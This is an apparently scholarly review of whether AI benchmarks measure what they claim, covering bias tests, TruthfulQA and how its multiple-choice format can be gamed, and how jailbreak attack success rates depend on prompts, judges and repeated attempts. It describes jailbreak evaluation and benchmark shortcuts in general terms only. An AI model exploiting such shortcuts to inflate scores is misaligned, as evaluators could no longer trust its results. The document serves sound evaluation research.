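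In a review subtitled *Evaluating Bias Evaluation in Language Models*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) examined 90 tests that use prompts or templates to look for bias. They recorded what each test aimed to measure and how it measured it. Test developers often left central parts of the aim or method unstated or ambiguous, and sometimes the method did not match the aim.

The two studies support different conclusions. The 2021 team read the test items, so a defective pair of sentences is evidence against the benchmark that contains it. The 2023 team mostly compared aims with methods, and when an aim is unstated, readers can't tell what a good result would look like. Neither team tried to measure whether bias scores predict discrimination when models are used.

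### Missing evidence is not a failed test

A benchmark published without validity evidence may still be valid. In discussing the review of 445 articles, *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) correctly reports that a little less than half of the benchmarks appeared without any reported validation. It then concludes that the systematic lack of "(evidence for) construct validity" makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That phrase combines a lack of validity, which would make a benchmark useless for its stated purpose, with a lack of evidence, which leaves its usefulness unknown.

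Bean and colleagues come close to the same mistake in a short summary for a general audience, where they write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". Their coders recorded what authors had written but did not run the benchmarks or check the scores against anything, so the review can't show that most benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

In the full article, Bean and colleagues are more careful, and one of their examples shows why the distinction matters. They demonstrate their checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM8K's creators had not analysed models' errors or reserved a set of questions for detecting whether a model had seen the problems in training. Other researchers later did both: some classified the errors, and others wrote a new set of similar questions, on which models did significantly worse, probably because the original problems had leaked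 into training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though they are less sure that it measures logical reasoning.

A coder who read only the original GSM8K paper would have missed all of this later evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. The same limitation applies to the 46.6 per cent of articles in which coders found no validity evidence. Some of the benchmarks in those articles may never have been validated. Some developers may have run tests but left out the results to meet a page limit, and other researchers may have tested some of the benchmarks since. The coding can't distinguish between these cases.

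### Papers that adopt a benchmark

All of these counts cover papers that introduce benchmarks. They don't show whether researchers who adopt an existing benchmark rely on its prior use in place of validity evidence, and the largest reviews deliberately excluded papers of that kind. Bean and colleagues were reviewing new benchmarks, so they screened out articles that described new techniques and reported improvements on various benchmarks. Yu and colleagues kept a paper only after confirming that it introduced a benchmark.

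*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on adoption. It covers 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), all published between November 2022 and November 2024. Because no central record shows which benchmarks researchers use, the paper estimates adoption mainly from citations per day.

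A benchmark's citation rate correlated strongly (rank correlation 0.71) with its best-known author's h-index, a measure of prominence based on how often a researcher's papers are cited. Benchmarks with working code also gathered citations faster than those with no accessible code. Chu and colleagues found no significant relation between citations and code quality.

The study does not conclude that researchers' fame causes others to adopt their benchmarks, since prominent researchers may build better ones. It did not record whether each benchmark had validity evidence, so its data can't show whether researchers prefer validated benchmarks. Citations are also an imprecise measure of use, because papers cite benchmarks that they criticise, improve on or mention only in passing.

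Chu and colleagues also collected 382 papers that covered the same three topics but did not introduce benchmarks. Many of these papers probably used an existing benchmark, so they would be a good starting point for counting the reasons researchers give for choosing one. Chu and colleagues used them only as a comparison group for citations and code, and did not record which benchmarks the papers used or why.

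Other surveys do not count how often benchmark papers offer validity evidence either. Solanke writes that benchmark users often rely on reputation, metric names and headline numbers, which is plausible, but gives no count. The catalogue does show why a familiar name is a poor guide to what a metric measures. Three benchmarks report a "safety score" of some kind, but in one it means that the model strictly withheld forbidden information, in another it is an equally weighted score for personalised safety, and in the third it is a weighted score for medical safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) draws on 373 studies of evaluation and safety, but it synthesises their findings in prose and avoids vote counting.

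There seems to be no published count of how many safety papers that adopt existing measures justify them by prior use, by validity evidence or not at all, although a small study could easily have been missed. The system cards and papers quoted earlier are not a representative sample.

The 53.4 per cent rate among papers that introduce benchmarks is not a reliable estimate of how often researchers use a benchmark with validity evidence, because they use some benchmarks far more than others. Suppose that 53 out of 100 benchmarks have validity evidence, and that ten of the 100 account for 90 per cent of all use. The share of uses backed by evidence would be at most 10 per cent if none of those ten has evidence, and at least 90 per cent if all ten do.

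Benchmark use seems to be concentrated in a few measures. Solanke places only seven of the 195 catalogued benchmarks in the top tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited work. Röttger and colleagues found that developers of leading models in 2024 also favoured a few datasets. The evidence behind the few popular measures therefore matters much more than the average across all benchmark papers.

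Even a complete record of the validity evidence in benchmark papers would not show why other researchers chose those benchmarks. One researcher may pick a well-tested benchmark only because a rival used it, while another may carefully check an untested one and report the check in an appendix. Distinguishing these cases would require reading the papers that use the benchmarks, including their appendices.

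## What earlier use of a measure does and does not show

Researchers who choose a benchmark because others have used it rarely explain why that should reassure anyone. Written out in full, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. Other researchers have used this measure.
2. If it did not reflect the property it is supposed to reflect, they would have noticed and said so.
3. The new study uses it in the same way, on similar models and for a similar purpose.
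4. So the measure probably works in the new study.

Earlier use is some reason to trust a benchmark, just as people reasonably trust a bridge that lorries cross every day. It is a weaker reason than it is for the bridge, which would eventually collapse if it were weak. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing still produces plausible numbers, so repeated use may not reveal the problem.

### Whether others used the same measure

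The claim that others have used a measure is often only partly true, because researchers have modified the measure. *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research* (Flake, Pek and Hehman, 2017) examined 433 scales (sets of questions that yield a score) in a random sample of articles from a leading psychology journal. Of these scales, 53 per cent came with a citation to earlier work, but researchers had modified 19 per cent of the cited scales. The evidence in the earlier work may not have applied to the modified versions.

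*Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers had scored the competitive reaction time task, a laboratory measure of aggression, in more than 150 ways across 130 publications. A reader who is told only that others have used the task therefore learns very little about any one of those scores.

Language models are also sensitive to small changes in procedure. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two papers that use the same questions with different prompts may therefore get very different results.

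A long list of users can also exaggerate how many people have judged a measure to be good. Dehghani and colleagues compare benchmarks to viral posts, because early citations probably encourage later ones. If 50 teams adopt a benchmark because one influential paper used it, that paper's team may be the only one that considered whether to trust it.

### Whether they would have noticed a fault

A lack of complaints from earlier users is stronger evidence that a benchmark is sound if those users were likely to find and report a fault. Suppose a benchmark has an even chance of being sound, and 50 papers have used it without complaint. If each team had a 1 per cent chance of finding and reporting a serious fault, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 would report it. The lack of complaints then raises the probability that the benchmark is sound only from 50 to 62 per cent. If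 each team had a 10 per cent chance, the probability would rise to more than 99 per cent.

This calculation treats the teams as independent. If all 50 ran the same code and looked only at the final score, they would be closer to a single team. With one team and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the probability rises only to about 53 per cent.

A team that runs a benchmark and reports the score would notice if the program crashed or every model got the same score, but probably not if the judge counted rambling as refusal, because the team has no independent refusal rate to compare with the benchmark's.

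Psychologists have some evidence about which faults in a measure its users miss. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, analysed 81,986 people's answers to 15 well-known questionnaires, which contained 26 scales. The check that psychologists report most often is internal consistency, which is whether answers to a scale's questions go together, and 88 per cent of the scales passed it. All the scales also gave similar results when people took them again.

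The scales did worse on less familiar tests. Only 73 per cent adequately fitted the structure their creators had proposed, and only one (4 per cent), Need for Cognition, passed a test of whether people of different ages and genders interpret the questions in the same way. It was also the only scale to pass every test. Hussey and Hughes suggest that the rarely reported tests may be stricter, or that researchers may have tuned their scales to do well on the familiar check at the expense of the others. Either way, a scale's popularity was a poor guide to how it would do on the rarely reported tests.

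The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputed these conclusions in *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), a post on his blog, Replication Index. He objected that the study ignored convergent and discriminant evidence. In another post, *Measurement invariance*, he reanalysed the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The simple model that Hussey and Hughes had used fitted the answers badly, scoring 0.734 on an index where 0.95 is a common threshold. When Schimmack added "method factors", which allow for influences on the answers other than the traits, the index rose to 0.953. He wrote that psychologists had known for more than 20 years that the simple model did not fit such data.

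Hussey and Hughes chose simple models because most researchers add up the questionnaire answers, which implicitly assumes such a model. Their result therefore applies to the scores as most people use them, while Schimmack's suggests that the questionnaire can still measure personality well if the analyst allows for other influences. The dispute also weakens the argument from prior use, though neither side emphasises this. If Schimmack is right, specialists had noticed the problem decades earlier, but other researchers kept adding up the answers.

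### What reuse is good for

One advantage of reusing a measure is that researchers can compare a new method with older ones. *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, says it focuses on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA partly "for comparability across methods". This is a good reason when the measure's errors affect every method about equally, but a weaker one when some methods gain more than others from a flaw, because the comparison then favours those methods.

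An existing measure also gives researchers less room to choose a flattering result. Flake and Fried point out that a researcher can score a ten-item questionnaire in 1,023 ways by adding up different subsets of its items. An established scoring rule removes most of those options if the researcher follows it.

Wide use of a measure also gives critics a reason to test its validity and data for doing so, although the use is not itself a test. Hussey and Hughes tested validity with answers that another project had collected between 2004 and 2007. Stewart and colleagues could audit HarmBench because the HELM Safety leaderboard had already run the same prompts on dozens of models.

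### Citing a use and citing a test

A citation after a benchmark's name may point to a study that only used the benchmark, one that tested it and found it sound, or one that tested it and found a fault. A citation to the paper that introduced the benchmark is especially ambiguous, because that paper may include tests of only some versions of the measure.

If a paper said "Following earlier work, we use TruthfulQA", it would report only that the benchmark had been used before. A more informative wording would be "We use TruthfulQA's free-answer questions with human graders; in the original study, outside readers disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of the reference answers", which gives a test result and the version tested. Flake and Fried recommend something close to this second wording. They want authors to summarise the existing validity evidence and consider whether it extends to the new population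 and setting.

Evidence of a measure's validity is worth looking for. Flake and Fried note that, in recent studies, common psychological measures with less published validity evidence were less likely to do well when researchers tested them on new data.

Often there is no validation test to cite. Flake and Fried describe a review of the scales used in Many Labs 2, a large project to repeat published psychology experiments. Of the 43 scales, 34 appeared to be the original researchers' own inventions, with no supporting validity information. Repeating an experiment with the same scale can show whether the result recurs, but not whether the scale measures what its name suggests.

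### Machine translation and BLEU

Machine translation researchers could cite many tests of their most popular metric, BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Ehud Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, diagnosing how well translation systems were doing during development, but not for judging individual texts, testing scientific hypotheses, or evaluating systems that do something other than translate.

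A researcher who had read only that BLEU correlates with human judgement could easily have missed these limits, and many users went beyond them. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that a growing number drew their conclusions solely from differences in BLEU scores, without human evaluation or a statistical significance test. Over the same period, other researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU.

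BLEU's history suggests that researchers may keep using a measure after its weaknesses are known. It remained useful for comparison because everyone reported it. But Marie and colleagues found researchers copying scores from earlier papers without confirming that the data and scoring were the same, which undermined even those comparisons.

### What TruthfulQA's creators tested

TruthfulQA is a good test of the argument from prior use because its creators published validity evidence and later users changed the measure. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model learns because people often write them. One question asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answers "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness.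 Lin and colleagues therefore also scored how informative the answers were.

Lin and colleagues checked their reference answers with two outside researchers. One saw a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the official choice on 7 per cent. The other answered 250 questions using the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6 per cent of the answers false.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models were failing for the intended reason. They had selected 437 of the questions by discarding ones that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the questions that remained might simply have been confusingly worded. They changed one to three words in questions to make them ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions but generally worse on the originals. Paraphrasing the originals made little difference. These results suggest that odd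 phrasing was not the main cause of the false answers, though they could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning.

For the main results, Lin and colleagues graded every answer themselves. They also trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to predict their grades. It usually matched 90 to 96 per cent of their grades on answers from models it had not trained on, but only 79.8 per cent when a prompt had led GPT-3 to write long answers. Marking all of those long answers false would have matched 64.3 per cent.

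Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for models that had seen no example questions. They said it did not cover long documents or extended conversations, and warned that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field.

### How later users changed it

In the original multiple-choice task, the model assigned a probability to each reference answer separately, without the other options in its prompt. The score, now called MC2, was the true answers' share of the total probability. Suppose a question's two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and its two false ones 0.03 and 0.04. The score is 0.03 divided by 0.10, or 30 per cent. Another scoring rule, MC1, gives credit only if the single best answer has the highest probability, so the same model would get zero on this question.

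Later users of TruthfulQA often showed a model all the options at once and asked it to pick one. A model could then do well by choosing the odd one out, because many of the false answers were paraphrases of one another. Lin and colleagues had written them to help grade free-form answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory reach 79.6 per cent accuracy without seeing the questions. When he built it, it reached about 67 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for random guessing.

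By then the benchmark was more than three years old and had over 1,300 citations. The flaw had lasted that long despite wide use, though that use may well have been why Turner took an interest.

The benchmark's creators responded quickly with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), which introduced a version with one true and one false answer to each question. They found that models performed very similarly on the old and new versions and concluded that past results were "likely valid". They argued that capable models should have done better on the old version if its extra options had given them useful clues, but nearly all did better on the new one.

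This comparison is evidence of validity because it counts against heavy use of the shortcut, but it can miss moderate use, since guessing succeeds half the time with two options and much less often with five. A model that knows 70 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest would score 85 per cent on the new version and about 77 per cent on the old one. If the shortcut raised its success on the old-version questions it can't answer from knowledge from 22 to 45 per cent, its old score would rise by about seven points to about 84 per cent, still below its score on the new version.

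The two-option version may not remove every clue either. *Judging by the Cover*, an analysis of surface features in TruthfulQA's answer pairs, found that 25 per cent of the true answers and 6 per cent of the false ones begin with a negation. Evans and colleagues recommended the two-option version because future models might exploit the flaws in the old one.

Some studies acted on this kind of evidence, such as *Truth Neurons* (2025), which cites Turner's result as the reason for adopting the two-option version. Others changed the task further for different purposes. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025), a study of how models make decisions under uncertainty, needed a fixed number of options and sometimes added answers to unrelated questions to reach it. That may suit the study's purpose, but an irrelevant answer does not help test whether a model repeats a popular misconception.

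The scoring of free answers also changed. *TruthFlow* (2025) has GPT-4 decide whether an answer is closer to the correct or the incorrect examples. A true statement that resembles neither set could fail this test, and the test's result depends on how well GPT-4 makes the comparison. The 2021 figures for GPT-judge don't measure how well GPT-4 does this.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) evaluated up to 192 models on each of eight benchmarks. They scored one of these, TruthfulQA, with BLEURT-20, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. They describe each judge they used as the one its benchmark prescribes, but Lin and colleagues, who created TruthfulQA, considered human evaluation the gold standard. In the 2021 tests, a metric based on BLEURT matched the human grades on 72.1 per cent of answers written by a person, compared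 with 89.5 per cent for GPT-judge. BLEURT's figure might be higher or lower for current models' answers.

*No One Size Fits All* also lists BLEU among the metrics for TruthfulQA's free-form answers. Reiter found no good support for using BLEU on tasks other than translation, and question answering is one of those tasks.

### Whether the 2021 evidence covers current models

The evidence about the reference answers has remained the most relevant, because those answers do not depend on which model is tested. But some answers have become outdated. Of the 256 questions that Turner examined, 19 did not specify a period, and he thought that the answers to about 15 of these could plausibly change, such as the date of the most recent pandemic.

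The disagreement of 6 to 7 per cent also matters more now. Lin and colleagues could dismiss it because their models generally differed by more than that, and the best model answered only 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. When several models score near the top, errors of that size in the answer key can change their ranking.

The evidence about why models fail has held up less well. In 2021, larger models tended to be less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating common falsehoods. Lin and colleagues already reported in an appendix that this trend had reversed for several newer models. Evans and colleagues reported that by 2025 the most capable models often had the highest scores, and that the old trend had disappeared even among models that had not been trained to act as assistants.

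The reversal does not show that TruthfulQA has stopped measuring truthfulness. Evans and colleagues argue that a good score requires both knowledge and what they call a truthful orientation, and that developers now train for that orientation. If every developer succeeded, the remaining differences in scores would mostly reflect knowledge. A higher score would then no longer indicate a stronger tendency to tell the truth, even with the same questions and answer key.

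Current models may also have seen the questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's items online. Across the 12 benchmarks they audited, items that appeared online tended to inflate accuracy. Lin and colleagues could not have tested for this in 2021, because they had not yet published the questions online.

The original evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow use, in which human graders score short free answers from models like those of 2021. Very little of it applies when a researcher gives a 2026 model five options to choose from and cites the original paper. The evidence from Evans and colleagues is closer to that use, but it concerns models from early 2025.

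### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

The psychology figures are a reason for caution about relying on familiar checks, but they don't show how many safety benchmarks are invalid. Hussey and Hughes tested self-report questionnaires, and nearly all of them failed the test of whether they measured the same thing across age and gender groups. An equivalent test for safety might check whether the same prompts measure refusal in small and large models, or in models from different developers. Safety benchmarks could fail that test at a quite different rate.

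Earlier use of a measure is weaker evidence in AI safety than in psychology, partly because it tends to go out of date sooner. A questionnaire that worked for adults ten years ago may need some revision, but human psychology has changed little since then. AI developers replace their models within months and can train the new ones specifically to do well on a benchmark.

The comparison with BLEU fails for a different reason, which is that safety researchers often have no shared standard for checking a metric. Reiter could compare BLEU scores with people's judgements of translations. People disagree about translations too, but they usually agree that a good one preserves the meaning of the original.

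In other respects, AI researchers have an easier task than psychologists. People who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer, and a psychologist cannot test the same person before and after changing one part of their education. An AI researcher can start each conversation afresh, reword every question, and compare copies of a model before and after safety training. Lin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind when they altered and paraphrased TruthfulQA's questions, and a team adopting the benchmark today could repeat them on the models it wants to study.

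## Testing the judge and the success rate it produces

Researchers test how well a model resists misuse by trying to make it comply with harmful requests. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which a judge decides the attempt succeeded, and use it to claim that one model is safer or one jailbreak more effective than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often do not support such claims.

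An attack success rate depends on the requests, the definition of success, the judge that applies the definition, and the rule for combining repeated attempts at the same request. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but we would still learn little from comparing them about which drug is better.

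### Whether the requests are harmful

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks using 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies prohibit. Even without a jailbreak, the models appeared to comply with 31 to 52 per cent of the prompts, and with as many as 94 per cent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that many of the prompts were harmless. One prompt in the adult content category, for example, asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works.

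They checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that complying with one prompt, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly violate the policy. Seven prompts were borderline, and complying with the other two would not violate it.

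Most of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials for various groups, and left out the details it would need. In three cases Llama 3 asked for more information. Another team might classify some of the borderline prompts differently, but Chu's team's conclusion that jailbreaks worked especially well against the ban on political activities is sound only if most of the ten prompts ask for something the policy bans.

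Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench ask for bomb-making instructions, so this one request accounts for nearly 5 per cent of the score. For their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, they chose 313 prompts that leading models refused and that a person could answer well with an hour of internet access. This choice makes answers easy to check but leaves out the rare knowledge that might make a model most dangerous.

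Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, preferred harmful requests that a search engine could not satisfy. One of them took 20 requests from AdvBench and 20 of HarmBench's longer, contextual requests, and spent ten minutes searching online for an answer to each. The searches answered half of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. The two benchmarks sample different kinds of harm.

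### What counts as success

Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. A malicious program counts even if its code contains errors, because they wanted to measure safety training separately from competence. Souly and colleagues instead measure how useful the answer would be to the person asking:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

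Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A detailed but unconvincing answer might get 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, for a score of 0.5. HarmBench would probably count the same answer as a complete success.

The choice of definition matters because jailbreaks can make answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality. A developer checking whether refusal training worked might reasonably use HarmBench's definition, but estimating how much a model helps criminals requires one closer to StrongREJECT's.

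### Scoring by refusal phrases

The simplest judge checks an answer against a list of refusal phrases. The method that AdvBench popularised counts an answer as a success if it contains none of them. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) prints such a list, which includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" but also "As an" and "It is not". A harmful answer containing "As an example" would therefore count as a refusal. A page of nonsense could also count as a success, since it need only avoid the listed phrases.

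Mazeika and colleagues found that when answers are scored by checking for listed phrases, changing their permitted length could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent, possibly because longer answers have more chances to include one of the phrases. They also tested several judges on random harmless paragraphs, which a judge should never mark as successes. AdvBench's phrase list correctly classified 28 per cent of them, and HarmBench's own judge, a language model trained for the task, correctly classified 98 per cent.

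Two studies from 2024 compared phrase lists and other judges with human judgments. For HarmBench, people labelled about 600 answers as successes or failures. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues used the median of five people's ratings for each of 1,361 answers. The two studies took their phrase lists from different papers.

| Judge | Agreement with people, HarmBench study | Average error on a 0–1 scale, StrongREJECT study | Correlation with people's ranking of jailbreaks, StrongREJECT study |
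|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| General model with the PAIR instructions | 88.4% | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 93.2% | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| General model with StrongREJECT's scoring guide | Not included | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase list greatly overstated success and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. HarmBench's classifier did well in both studies, and the StrongREJECT result is more persuasive because a different team obtained it. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions to match their human labels, then trained the classifier to imitate GPT-4. They measured the 93.2 per cent figure on those same labels, so it may be slightly too high.

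Researchers still use lists of refusal phrases to judge answers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main judge of about 215,000 answers because the method is free and instantaneous. The paper acknowledges that the list can miss creative refusals and also reports results from a model judge. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also scored AdvBench by matching phrases but used a model judge for HarmBench, so this difference in scoring could affect how closely the two benchmarks agree.

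### Newer tests of classifiers and model judges

The 2024 results cover answers from older models. Several teams have since tested judges on other answers, with very mixed results.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five of the methods use a general-purpose model as the judge, and Mu gave all five the same model so that differences would come from the methods. JADES, which divides a request into weighted parts and scores each part, matched the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the first set and 95.2 per cent of the second. StrongREJECT's scoring guide came second on both. HarmBench's classifier, the sixth method, matched the labels on 88.3 per cent of the first set.

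A judge can match most human labels and still count many failures as successes. On the second set, the method from a benchmark called JailbreakBench matched 85.5 per cent of the labels, but people had labelled more than a third of the successes it reported as failures. Only 73 of the 330 answers in that set were successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have matched 78 per cent. Mu also notes that the teams behind JADES and another of the methods created the two datasets, which may therefore share those methods' assumptions about success.

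Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested HarmBench's classifier and three small general-purpose models on 596 of the HarmBench study's human-labelled answers. The classifier caught 97 per cent of the successes people had identified, but about one in six of the answers it labelled successes were wrong. The small models caught 65, 17 and 6 per cent. Gao's figures imply a success rate of about 45 per cent using the human labels, 53 per cent using the classifier, and 36, 8 and 3 per cent using the small models. Gao did not tune the small models' instructions, and larger models would probably do better. But readers can't tell which kind of judge a study used if it is described only as a "model judge".

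*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The study collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models and used them to test four judges, including HarmBench's classifier. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. When the models received the harmful requests without a jailbreak, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of those from Gemma 27B.

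People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's trained judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so these near-chance figures cannot be applied to all answers. The study shows that other judges are a poor check on answers that one judge has flagged. Adding more judges may not help much, since they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

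Schwinn and colleagues also found that average accuracy rose to 70 per cent when they kept only the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to judge. They suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. If so, limiting a benchmark to easy cases would make its judge more accurate but cover less of what people mean by harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise concludes that model judges are better at spotting violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though it measured the judges' consistency and did not check their verdicts against human labels.

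Some recent studies have good evidence for their judges. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A person labelled 185 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the person's agreement with the judge on unsafe compliance was high (kappa 0.86) and stable across the languages. That stability matters more than the overall figure, because a judge that was worse at Chinese could have created a false difference between languages. For *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five model judges on whether an answer was harmful agreed with the majority vote of three people (kappa 0.78) nearly as well as the people agreed with one another (0.84).

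By contrast, the judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health counselling, agreed with experts on 78 to 87 per cent of answers but had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.33 to 0.39. When experts call most answers harmful, a judge can agree with them often just by doing the same.

### How judge errors change the rate

The effect of a judge's errors on the success rate depends on two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose that a model truly complies with a share *a* of the requests, with one answer to each. The judge correctly flags TPR × *a* of all the answers and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *a*), so on average:

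expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. Both systems comply with half of the requests, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's answers.

| | TPR | FPR | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
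| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. The judge misses more of A's real successes and wrongly counts more of B's responses as successes, perhaps because B words its refusals unusually. A larger sample would make this false gap look more certain without correcting it.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies whether AI agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier tasks. A person checked the judge on 855 pairs of answers, each with one answer produced with memory and one without. The judge agreed with the person on 95.5 per cent of the answers without memory but only 86.8 per cent of those with it, and nearly all the errors were false alarms.

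The published figures imply that the person rated about 10 per cent of answers unsafe without memory and about 20 per cent with it, while the judge rated about 13 per cent and 33 per cent unsafe. Memory did make the agents less safe in this sample, but the judge made the effect look roughly twice as large.

Judge errors can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and others in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

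If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the expected gap between their reported rates is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so an imperfect judge makes real differences look smaller. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, uses similar reasoning. Its judge made 43 false alarms and three misses on 500 human-labelled answers, and the paper concludes that its results, if anything, understate the improvement. This conclusion holds if the defence leaves the judge's error rates unchanged, but a defence can also change how a model phrases its answers, and so how often the judge misclassifies them.

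False positives inflate the measured success rate most when the true rate is low. Gao's results imply a false positive rate of about 16 per cent for HarmBench's classifier. At that rate, a model that complied with 5 per cent of requests would appear to comply with about 20 per cent. The actual inflation is probably smaller for models that mostly give plain refusals, because Mazeika and colleagues selected similar numbers of apparent successes and failures for people to label.

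Researchers can correct the reported rate by solving the formula for *a*:

estimated true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. *Catching One in Five* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Researchers need a human-labeled sample of answers to estimate both error rates, and a separate sample for each system if the rates might differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts the approach to testing whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit.

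Dividing by TPR − FPR also magnifies sampling error, and the correction fails if the two rates are equal. Still, leaving judge scores uncorrected can be worse. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), significance tests on uncorrected judge scores often showed differences that did not exist, while tests with a correction kept such errors near the intended level.

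Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction. They multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "successes" that are real. This removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed. For system A, it would give 0.38, below the true rate of 0.5.

### One attempt or many

Even with a perfect judge, researchers have to decide how to count repeated attempts at the same request. Some record one answer per request, while others count the request as a success if any of several answers succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

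1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, the result is about 0.98, so the same model would have a success rate of 1 per cent on one attempt and about 98 per cent over 392. Both figures would be correct, but the higher one describes someone who keeps trying and can recognise a useful answer.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their jailbreak and 0.31 for an older one on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's team generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the most promising, but generated only one with the older method. Huang's method may be better, but these two rates aren't enough to show it.

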